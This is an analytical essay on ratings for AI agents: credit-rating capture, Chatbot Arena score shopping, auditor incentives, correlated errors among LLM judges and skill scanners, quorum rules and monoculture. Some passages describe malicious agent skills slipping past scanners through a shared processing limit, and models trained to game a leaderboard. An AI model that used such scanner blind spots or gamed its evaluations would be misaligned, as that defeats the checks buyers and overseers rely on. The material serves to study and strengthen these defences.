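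By contrast, the same economists found in a 2007 paper that competition reduced banks' incentive to oversell their own products. They attribute the difference partly to issuers' ability to buy ratings from both agencies, which means two raters need not be direct substitutes. A supplier could likewise collect scores from every rater that views it favorably.

### The mortgage ratings of 2000 to 2007

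Mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of a pool of home loans, were the largest test of a ratings industry paid by issuers. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of them between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the official US investigation. Over much of the same period, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products, according to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

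In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating, AAA, to 9,029 mortgage securities, or more than 30 every working day. They were worth $869 billion, and 83% of them were later downgraded. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes these figures from a statement at a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Investors relied on the ratings, often blindly, and rules required some of them to. The commission blamed the failures at Moody's on pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and the pursuit of market share, as well as on flawed computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight. An honest agency with a bad model of house prices would also have issued too many AAA ratings, so the downgrades alone do not prove capture.

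Better evidence comes from comparing the ratings with the agencies' own models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools bonds or loans and divides the income into slices called tranches. The AAA tranche is paid first, and the larger it is, the more of the pool the issuer can sell as very safe.

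A leading agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. Griffin and Tang's working paper puts the average excess at 12.1%, enough to turn a $70 million tranche into a $78 million one. CDOs that did worst in the model tended to get the largest adjustments, and larger adjustments preceded more severe downgrades. The model's direct results were more accurate than the ratings, although an agency may have good reasons to overrule a model in other cases. The pattern fits a wish to please issuers, but it doesn't show why any particular analyst made an adjustment.

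Researchers disagree about how much of the inflation came from shopping. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) examined CDOs built largely from housing debt and found that tranches with only one rater were more likely to be downgraded. Shopping would produce this pattern, because an issuer that received one good rating and one bad one would publish only the good one.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found the opposite pattern among AAA tranches of CDOs, where those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The two agencies disagreed considerably about the risks, yet usually approved AAA tranches of identical size. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other approved a larger AAA tranche than its own model supported, which the paper calls catering.

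The two studies looked at different groups of CDOs and different outcomes, one at downgrades and the other at defaults, so both may be right. For agents, a second opinion protects against shopping but may not protect against catering. If a purchasing agent demands scores from two raters, and both raise their scores to keep the supplier's business, the agent will receive two inflated scores.

### What happens when a new rater enters

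Three studies of real markets reached different conclusions about the effects of new competitors. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied Fitch's growth as a competitor to Moody's and S&P in corporate bonds. Stronger competition from Fitch coincided with lower-quality ratings, and Bolton and colleagues cite this finding in support of their model.

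*Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) studied Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more informative. Issuers still paid S&P, but investors could now compare its ratings with those from Egan-Jones.

In *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012), Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips examined S&P's entry into insurance ratings, a market A.M. Best had dominated. S&P set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar grade. Strong insurers had a reason to seek S&P's stricter rating because it distinguished them from weaker insurers with the same A.M. Best grade.

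| Study | Entrant | Who paid the entrant | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Milbourn | Fitch, in corporate bonds | Issuers | Rating quality fell |
| Xia | Egan-Jones, in corporate bonds | Investors | S&P's ratings improved |
| Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips | S&P, in insurance | Insurers | The entrant set a stricter standard |

None of these studies assigned competition at random. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have deteriorated anyway, and Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. Together, the studies still suggest that adding raters doesn't consistently make ratings better or worse. Who pays seems to matter, but the insurance case shows that a rater can gain by being strict even when those it rates pay it.

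Competition among raters can prevent capture only if buyers notice which raters are strict. If a purchasing agent accepts a score of 90 from any rater, suppliers have no reason to seek a demanding one. The agent can give them a reason by accepting 80 from a strict rater while requiring 90 from a lenient one. To do that, it needs a record of how each rater's past scores compared with later results. It could build one from deliveries and complaints, though the record would be too short to judge a rater that is new or covers only a few suppliers.

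Even good records help only if buyers can see the ratings. In private credit, where insurers and funds lend outside public markets, many ratings go only to the lender and its regulator. A 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned that life insurers' reliance on smaller agencies for such ratings could lead to inflated assessments. Outsiders cannot easily compare ratings they never see, so they have little chance to punish a generous agency.

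Competition probably helps more when the threat is a rater's owner or a government. If a government orders one rater to approve a tool that spies on its users, a rater in another country can still warn agents about it. If a large platform buys a rater and uses it to promote the platform's own agents, rival raters have a reason to expose it. But this protects agents only if they consult the other raters, and the platform can discourage that by making its own rater the default.

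### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A form of rating shopping has already occurred in AI model rankings, and it did not depend on a fee for each good result. Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks them to pick the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. Companies, investors and the press closely followed the resulting leaderboard.

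*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the Arena using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that the Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Academic laboratories tested no private versions during the three months of monitoring.

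To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model in March 2025. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The scores had margins of error of roughly 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. But a developer that can publish the higher-scoring copy and withdraw the other gains four places without improving its model. Two versions of another model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

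Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. The test with identical copies is still convincing because it does not rely on guesses about other companies' motives and anyone with access could repeat it.

Developers could also train their models for the rating. The audit estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with prompts similar to the Arena's, with little benefit on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena.

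A second leaderboard would expose a model trained only to do well on the first, if buyers checked both. It would also give developers another result to choose from. A company whose model came first on one of five leaderboards could advertise that result and leave out the other four.

The paper mainly recommends publishing every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. A rater of agents could adopt the same rules. It would also need to check that customers get the version it tested, because the Arena could not guarantee that the model on its leaderboard was the one on sale.

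### Changing who chooses and who pays

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main credit rating agencies agreed that issuers would pay for a rating upfront, whatever the result. In a model by Bolton and colleagues, upfront payment removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but leaves issuers free to shop for the highest rating. The researchers therefore recommend that agencies also publish every rating an issuer requests.

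Neither rule fully solves the problem. A rater that has already collected its fee may put less effort into the work, which is why Bolton and colleagues also call for oversight of rating methods. The rater may also still want to please the customer to win its business next year. And a supplier can shop among raters without requesting any ratings if it can predict which rater will be generous. This may be easier with agents than with bonds, because a developer could privately run a rater's public tests before deciding whether to apply.

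*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditors competed for this work, yet they systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

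For two years, the researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly selected group of plants, assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that broke the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

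This is stronger evidence than the studies of credit ratings because the plants that faced the new rules were chosen at random. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than an agent's general trustworthiness, because a second technician can sample the same chimney, while an agent may behave differently with each task.

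A registry could copy the scheme by charging every supplier a fee, choosing its rater at random and sending a sample of cases to a second rater. Suppose the registry re-checks 10% of ratings and a rater caught lying loses $20,000 in future work. The expected penalty for one false score would be $2,000, enough to deter a rater from taking a small bribe. But a supplier that expects to take millions from thousands of agents could pay a much larger bribe, so the registry would need to re-check suppliers with many customers more often.

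The registry would then control the money and the assignments, which would make it worth capturing. It could quietly send favoured suppliers to lenient raters. Publishing the method of random selection in advance would make this easier to detect, but somebody would still have to decide which raters are eligible.

The agents that rely on ratings could pay for them instead. If a thorough test costs $1,000, 10,000 purchasing agents could cover it for 10 cents each. But the first buyer can pass the score to the rest for free. Buyers can want generous ratings too. An investor allowed to buy only highly rated bonds may welcome a rater that gives more bonds high ratings, and a company that sells purchasing agents may prefer a rater whose scores let its agents complete more orders.

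An underwriter, like the one in Hua and colleagues' payment standard, has a more direct reason to be accurate, because it loses money when its judgement is inflated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that nobody in the chain from mortgage broker to investment bank "had enough skin in the game". An underwriter has that stake as long as it holds enough money to pay claims and does not pass the risk to someone who examines it less carefully.

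### Raters of agents in 2026

Agent safety ratings have no common payment model yet, and existing services differ in how much control they give the rated party. ERC-8004's Validation Registry resembles Gujarat's old system because an agent's owner picks the validator. Hlido lets anyone request a first audit, including a rival or a potential customer. Anonymous requesters can order up to five free audits a day and identified ones up to 50, and Hlido publishes the scorecards.

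Reviews that the rated party did not order make shopping for a good rating harder, because a developer cannot decline a bad result. Such ratings are extremely rare in credit markets, and Bolton and colleagues leave them out of their model. Audits that are free to the developer still cost the rater money, and a rater that later needs more income could seek it from the developers it reviews.

Appeals can reintroduce some shopping. Anyone can report a faulty review to Hlido, and the report can trigger a new test. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but developers will contest low scores and keep quiet about scores that are too high. If every supplier that scored below 90 could get one new test and keep the better score, the supplier deserving 85 would pass 29% of the time instead of 16%. Hlido asks for proof that the original result is wrong, which should limit these retests. A rater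 could also retest a random sample of high scores and publish the average of each supplier's tests.

An experiment could measure how much competition achieves without such rules. Researchers would build several hundred test agents, half of them with hidden faults, then recruit people to act as owners and pay them a bonus for each agent that scored at least 90. Some owners would have access to one rater and others to three. Within each group, half the owners would choose and pay their raters and publish only the results they liked. For the other half, a central fund would assign and pay the raters and publish every result. Buyers would see how earlier purchases had turned out and could change which raters they relied on. The experiment would have to last long enough for bad raters to lose customers.

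The main result would be, for each group, the share of faulty agents that reached 90 and the share of sound agents that did not. If three raters let through fewer faulty agents than one rater did, even when the owners chose and paid them, competition alone would be reducing capture. If three raters did better only under central payment and full publication, adding raters would not substitute for changing the rules.

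## Do several services fail independently?

Even raters that nobody has captured make mistakes. How much an agent gains by consulting several of them depends on how often they are wrong about the same supplier.

Suppose each of three services wrongly approves 2% of bad suppliers. The purchasing agent follows a quorum rule, which states how many services must agree before it acts, and buys only if at least two of the three approve. If the services' errors are independent, the chance that a bad supplier gets through is:

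3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

The first term covers the three ways exactly two services can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. A single service would approve 200 out of 10,000 bad suppliers, while the quorum rule would approve about 12.

Now suppose a fifth of each service's errors come from a common cause, such as a batch of fake reviews that all three read. The common cause makes all three misjudge about 0.4% of bad suppliers. Each service also independently misjudges about another 1.6%, and two or more services make these independent errors on the same supplier for 3 × 0.016² × 0.984 + 0.016³, or about 0.08%, of bad suppliers. The total is about 0.48%, so 48 bad suppliers get through instead of 12. The common cause accounts for 40 of them, and adding services that read the same reviews would not stop those 40.

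The agent could require all three services to approve a supplier. The last column of the table shows how many honest suppliers this would reject if each service refused 5% of them, independently of the others.

| Rule | Bad suppliers approved, independent errors | Bad suppliers approved, a fifth of errors shared | Good suppliers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.48% | 0.7% |
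| All three | 0.0008% | 0.40% | 14% |

Requiring all the services to agree makes false approvals extremely rare if their errors are independent. If the errors have a common cause, unanimity only lowers the false approval rate from 0.48% to 0.40%, and the agent turns away about 20 times as many good suppliers as it would under the two-of-three rule.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Services can fail together even if they share no data, software or staff. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a study of N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task and a computer takes the majority answer.

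In their model, every input has a difficulty *θ*, the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

If the programs failed independently, only the squared mean would remain. That requires zero variance, so every input must be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

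The same formula applies to ratings. Suppose 90% of bad suppliers are ordinary and 10% are well disguised, and each service wrongly approves 1% of the first group and 20% of the second. Each service's average error rate is 2.9%, so two fully independent services would both approve a bad supplier 0.08% of the time. If their errors are independent only within each group, the rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.41%, about five times as high.

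Fraud could make matters worse, because the model assumes that inputs arrive at random, whereas fraudsters choose what their inputs look like. If they all learned to look like the hardest 10% of cases, both services would be wrong 4% of the time.

A larger panel can even be wrong more often than a smaller one. Eckhardt and Lee point out that when more than half of the possible programs fail on an input, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. A fraud that fools 60% of raters gets past a single rater 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% and a majority of nine 73%.

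Services with different blind spots do much better. If the second service also has trouble with 10% of bad suppliers, but a different 10%, both are wrong only 0.05% of the time, compared with 0.08% if their errors were independent. An agent choosing a second service should therefore look for one that catches what the first misses, even if its average accuracy is no better.

### Experiments with separately written programs

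The classic test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Working separately, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and it had to pass 200 trial cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

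The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed on the same two inputs.

Separating the programmers did not prevent shared faults. All the shared faults the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' poor grasp of numerical analysis, since the specification was clear.

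Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students criticized the experiment for using a casual classroom process, a small problem and too little testing. They also said that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any failure rate published for a UCLA experiment. They also found no sign that the later UCLA study had tested for independence. It counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

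The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. The objection about scale is more convincing, because all of these programs were small and written by students. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They claimed only that redundancy might be less reliable than calculated by assuming independence, not that it was useless.

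*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the trial cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

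Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average majority vote of three failed on 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. A vote easily corrects a mistake that only one program makes, but it did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

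### AI models that share mistakes

Many trust services use language models to read code, reviews or websites, so when models make the same errors, the services' ratings can too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

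Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but switching to another leading model may not remove the ones that remain.

For a service that only approves or refuses, two wrong answers always match, so what matters is how often both are wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation between their errors, the number of effective votes is:

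*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so an agent that treated their agreement as near-certain would be badly overconfident. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on two similar sets of questions the best member beat the panel. Only about 7% of the panel's shortfall came from items that divided the human judges, so the models evidently share blind spots that differ from what people find hard.

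These questions are often ambiguous, and some of the models are old. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from October. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and using vendors' higher-tier models did not fix this.

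Choosing models for their diversity seems to help only slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference could be due to chance. A purchasing agent that consults three services running on three companies' models therefore probably gets less protection than the number of services suggests.

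### Scanners of agent skills

The best data on working trust services come from scanners that check skills, the add-on packages for AI agents. These scanners rarely agree, which makes them look very independent at first.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills on ClawHub, the registry whose download counter Silverfort manipulated. Three scanners had checked nearly all of them. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines and looks for known malware. A static analyser searches for risky patterns in the code and text. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and permissions are risky. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one and 468 were flagged by all three.

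The scanners look for different things, so their rare agreement does not mean that their errors are independent. SkillSpector, for example, flags almost half of all skills because it warns about risk, which many non-malicious skills carry. Disagreement also does not show which scanner is wrong, and when all three miss a malicious skill, there is no disagreement to notice.

ClawHub's final verdicts, which classed 206 skills as malicious and 41,743 as clean, provide a rough check. The table shows what would happen if the registry blocked every skill that a scanner flagged.

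| Scanner | Malicious skills blocked | Clean skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 73% | 4% |
| Static analysis | 13% | 3% |
| SkillSpector | 7% | 33% |
| Any of the three | 76% | 37% |

Requiring all three scanners to pass a skill would stop only slightly more malicious skills than VirusTotal alone, while blocking about eight times as many clean ones. This comparison assumes that SkillSpector's warnings block a skill. NVIDIA does not intend them to, but a careless unanimity rule would use them that way.

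The three scanners' misses were close to independent. VirusTotal missed 27% of the malicious skills, the static analyser 87% and SkillSpector 93%. If the misses were fully independent, all three scanners would be expected to miss the same 22% of skills, and the actual figure was 24%. With only 206 skills, chance could easily explain the difference.

This is encouraging, but the true overlap is probably larger, because a language model issued nearly all of the final verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, and no human had checked the published labels. A malicious skill that fooled every scanner would often have fooled the final review too and been labeled clean.

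In June 2026, Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding five malicious skills on ClawHub that the registry had not blocked. One had evaded both VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner by exploiting a processing limit that many scanners have. VirusTotal's 70 engines were little help because one trick can defeat every engine with the same limit. Another security company had publicly described that skill in March, yet it was still available in mid-May. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such threats, but OpenClaw evidently took the findings seriously and deleted all five skills.

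Scanners can also share false alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. The researchers then took 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-based scanner had rated as high risk, and checked them against the software projects they came from. Only 15 still looked suspicious.

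Agreement between two scanners was therefore weak evidence of malice, because both had judged the skills without looking at the surrounding project and so lacked the same information. The later check also has limits, because a language model did most of it from excerpts, and a careful attacker could build an innocent-looking project. Two researchers also reviewed 18 of the projects by hand and judged all 18 benign.

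### Counting causes instead of names

A rule such as "two of three" treats every service as a separate vote. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) developed a more flexible approach for databases copied across many servers, some of which might give false answers. The designer lists fail-prone sets, which are groups of servers that could all fail together. Their examples are servers under the same administrator, which someone might capture together, and servers with the same hardware and software, which the same break-in might defeat.

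A reader accepts an answer only if the servers that gave it do not all belong to one fail-prone set, which is a set of servers that could fail together. As long as all the faulty servers at any moment fall within one such set, at least one of the servers that gave an accepted answer is not faulty.

A purchasing agent could use the same rule for ratings. Suppose it can consult four services:

| Service | Main data | AI model | Operator |
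|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public reviews | Model 1 | Company 1 |
| B | Public reviews | Model 2 | Company 2 |
| C | Laboratory tests | Model 2 | Company 3 |
| D | Payment records | Model 3 | Company 3 |

Fake reviews could mislead A and B, a flaw in Model 2 could mislead B and C, and anyone who captured Company 3 would control C and D. The fail-prone sets are therefore {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}. A plain two-of-four rule would accept approval from any of the six pairs. The stricter rule excludes the three fail-prone pairs and accepts only A with C, A with D, or B with D.

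If Company 3 fails, the rule also stops the agent from buying from anyone. Only A and B are left, and their joint approval does not count because they read the same reviews. To avoid this, no two fail-prone sets may together include all the services. A fifth service with its own data, model and operator would solve the problem, because the agent could then pair it with A or B. Malkhi and Reiter's own condition is stricter because it covers databases that users also write to, where faulty servers may return old data.

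The list can also include other causes of shared failure. Raters paid by suppliers may all inflate their scores to keep customers, so an agent could put them in one set even if they are separate companies. Services that rent servers from the same cloud provider may go offline together, though an outage stops them from answering rather than making their answers wrong. Browsers such as Chrome apply a related idea by requiring a website's certificate to appear in more than one transparency log.

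Data sources probably deserve the most attention when judging whether services fail independently. In the tests by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, giving the same models a second source usually exposed the forged record. Testing the valves in a laboratory adds more to a score based on reviews than having another model read the same reviews.

The method depends on knowing what the services share, which they may not disclose. Company names are a poor guide. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, but found that they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Services also change suppliers, so a list of what they share may be accurate today and wrong next month. An agent could require each service to declare its data sources, models and owners, and assume that any service that refuses shares everything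 with the others.

Fail-prone sets do not solve the problem of hard cases either. If a disguise fools services with different data, models and operators, no set on the list will contain all the faulty services, though an exposure limit would still cap the loss.

### Testing for shared errors

Testers cannot determine how independent services are just by comparing them with one another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses contradictions in two models' answers to derive a minimum for the error they share, without needing the right answers. But two models that are consistently wrong in the same way produce no contradictions, so testers need cases whose true status they know.

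Testers could build several thousand harmless test agents and skills with hidden faults, along with sound ones that look similar. They would submit each one to every major service at the same time, before the services could learn from one another's verdicts. They would record which services misjudged each case and which data, models and owners those services shared. Some of the faulty cases should come from people paid to fool as many services as possible, because a random sample would miss the disguises that fraudsters prefer.

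The results should include how often all the services were wrong at once. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof by Chen that correlations between pairs cannot reveal that rate. Three services might rarely fail in pairs yet share one weakness that causes most of the damage.

The sample would have to be large. With 1,000 bad cases, the two-of-three rule in the opening example would let through about one if errors were independent and about five if a fifth of them were shared, a difference too small to detect with confidence. With 10,000 cases, the figures would be 12 and 48. Testing could not confirm much lower failure rates, such as a unanimous panel approving only 8 bad suppliers in a million. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments cannot establish independence for software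 that must almost never fail.

For ordinary purchases, the useful comparison is between panels of services that share a data source, model or operator and panels that share none of these. If the panels that share nothing let through about as many bad purchases as they would if their members failed independently, even when people are trying to fool them, agents can count each member as a separate vote. If those panels do little better than their best member, an agent should pay for only that service and spend the rest of its budget on inspecting the goods.

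## Is it harmful when many agents act on the same rating?

A shared rating can cause harm even when it is accurate. Suppose a valve supplier has earned its score of 93 and can fill 2,000 orders a month. If 10,000 purchasing agents order from it in the same week, most will have to wait while other good suppliers stand idle.

### Competing for the same supplier

Crowding can also lower the quality of what buyers get. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate still available on its list.

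The same thing can happen with suppliers. Suppose two manufacturers each need one supplier and can choose from three small workshops, one good and two poor. Each workshop can take only one customer. A manufacturer's own tests rank the good workshop first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A shared rating is more accurate, ranking it first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%. The table shows one manufacturer's chance of getting the good workshop.

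| | Rival uses its own tests | Rival uses the shared rating |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own tests | 44% | 42.25% |
| Uses the shared rating | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Each manufacturer has a better chance with the shared rating whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, worse than the 44% they would have had with their own weaker tests. The difference arises when the first manufacturer picks a poor workshop. A second one with its own tests still finds the good workshop 70% of the time, but with the same mistaken list it does so only 57% of the time.

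Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the private rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking will have this effect if two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on that list. The firm that picks second therefore gains more from a fresh ranking than from moving down the shared one.
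- The firm that picks second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left.

The theorem allows for shared rankings that do no harm. If the shared rating put the good workshop first 75% of the time and second 20%, one manufacturer would get it 95% of the time, compared with 88% when both use their own tests. The harm also depends on scarcity. If the good workshop could serve both manufacturers, each would do better with the more accurate rating. The result therefore matters more for small workshops and scarce parts than for software tools that can serve everyone.

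Later work suggests that the loss is usually modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the worst-case loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model and concluded that monoculture "is not that bad". In the simulations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), firms did best when they shared the average of many independent estimates, slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all shared a single ordinary estimate. Sharing was therefore less of a problem than relying on a single estimate. A trust service could get the same benefit by averaging ratings from several raters, provided the raters' errors were independent.

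### Rejected by everyone

Shared ratings also concentrate the harm from mistakes on fewer suppliers. Suppose 20 buyers each wrongly reject 5% of honest suppliers. If their errors are independent, an honest supplier loses one buyer on average and almost never loses all 20. If they share one rating with the same error rate, the average loss is still one buyer, but 5% of honest suppliers lose every buyer.

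Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenisation", the extent to which the same people or groups get bad results from every decision-maker. They proposed that sharing components, such as training data, increases homogenisation, and tested this on standard fairness datasets. Sharing training data reliably increased it, usually more for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks), because how developers adapted the model made a large difference.

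An agent wrongly marked unsafe could find it hard to recover when all buyers rely on a single shared rating. If nobody buys from it, it can't build the record of good deliveries that would show the mistake. It needs a way to appeal, or a few buyers willing to risk small trial orders.

### Following a rating because others do

Buyers may want to make the same choices as other buyers, for example because a supplier with many customers is more likely to stay in business and keep making spare parts. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that this wish can lead rational people to rely too heavily on public information.

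In their model, everyone sees the same public signal and also has a private one. Let *a* be the precision of the public signal and *b* that of the private one, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be how much each person cares about matching the others instead of being right. The weight each person puts on the public signal is:

*a* / [*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)]

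Suppose the public rating of a supplier is 90, a purchasing agent's own tests give 70, and the two are equally precise, so *a* = *b* = 1. An agent that cares only about quality gives each half the weight and settles on 80. If *r* = 0.5, it also has to guess what the others will do. It expects their tests to average 80, its own best estimate of the supplier's quality, but it knows that they have all seen the 90. If they weighted both sources equally, they would settle on about 85, so the agent moves halfway there, to 82.5. The others reason the same way and also move closer to 90, so the agent moves a little further. The process ends at 83.3, where the public rating has two thirds of the weight instead of half.

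Agents become less accurate when they give the public rating more weight than its precision justifies. The table shows their average squared error under Morris and Shin's formula, scaled so that the error from private tests alone is 1.

| Precision of the public rating, compared with private tests | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public rating | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
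| One half | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

In the example with equal precision and *r* = 0.5, agents rely on the rating too much but are still much better off than without it. Making a public rating slightly more precise does harm only if *a*/*b* is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which requires *r* above 0.5.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that this expression is never more than one eighth. Improving the public signal can therefore do harm only if its error variance is at least eight times that of each person's private information. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any one company does. Morris, Shin and Tong, replying under the same title, called the comment an important contribution and accepted that it opened a debate about the size of the effect.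 James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, later found stronger support for Morris and Shin's conclusion when the central bank also acts on the economy directly.

Svensson's argument applies well to a laboratory that tests suppliers for thousands of buyers. It is weaker for an open review score that one fake rating can move, because that score could easily be eight times as noisy as a buyer's own delivery records. New buyers have no such records, and in Morris and Shin's model a better public signal always helps people with no private information. The buyers most likely to be harmed are established ones that ignore their own good records to follow a poor but popular score.

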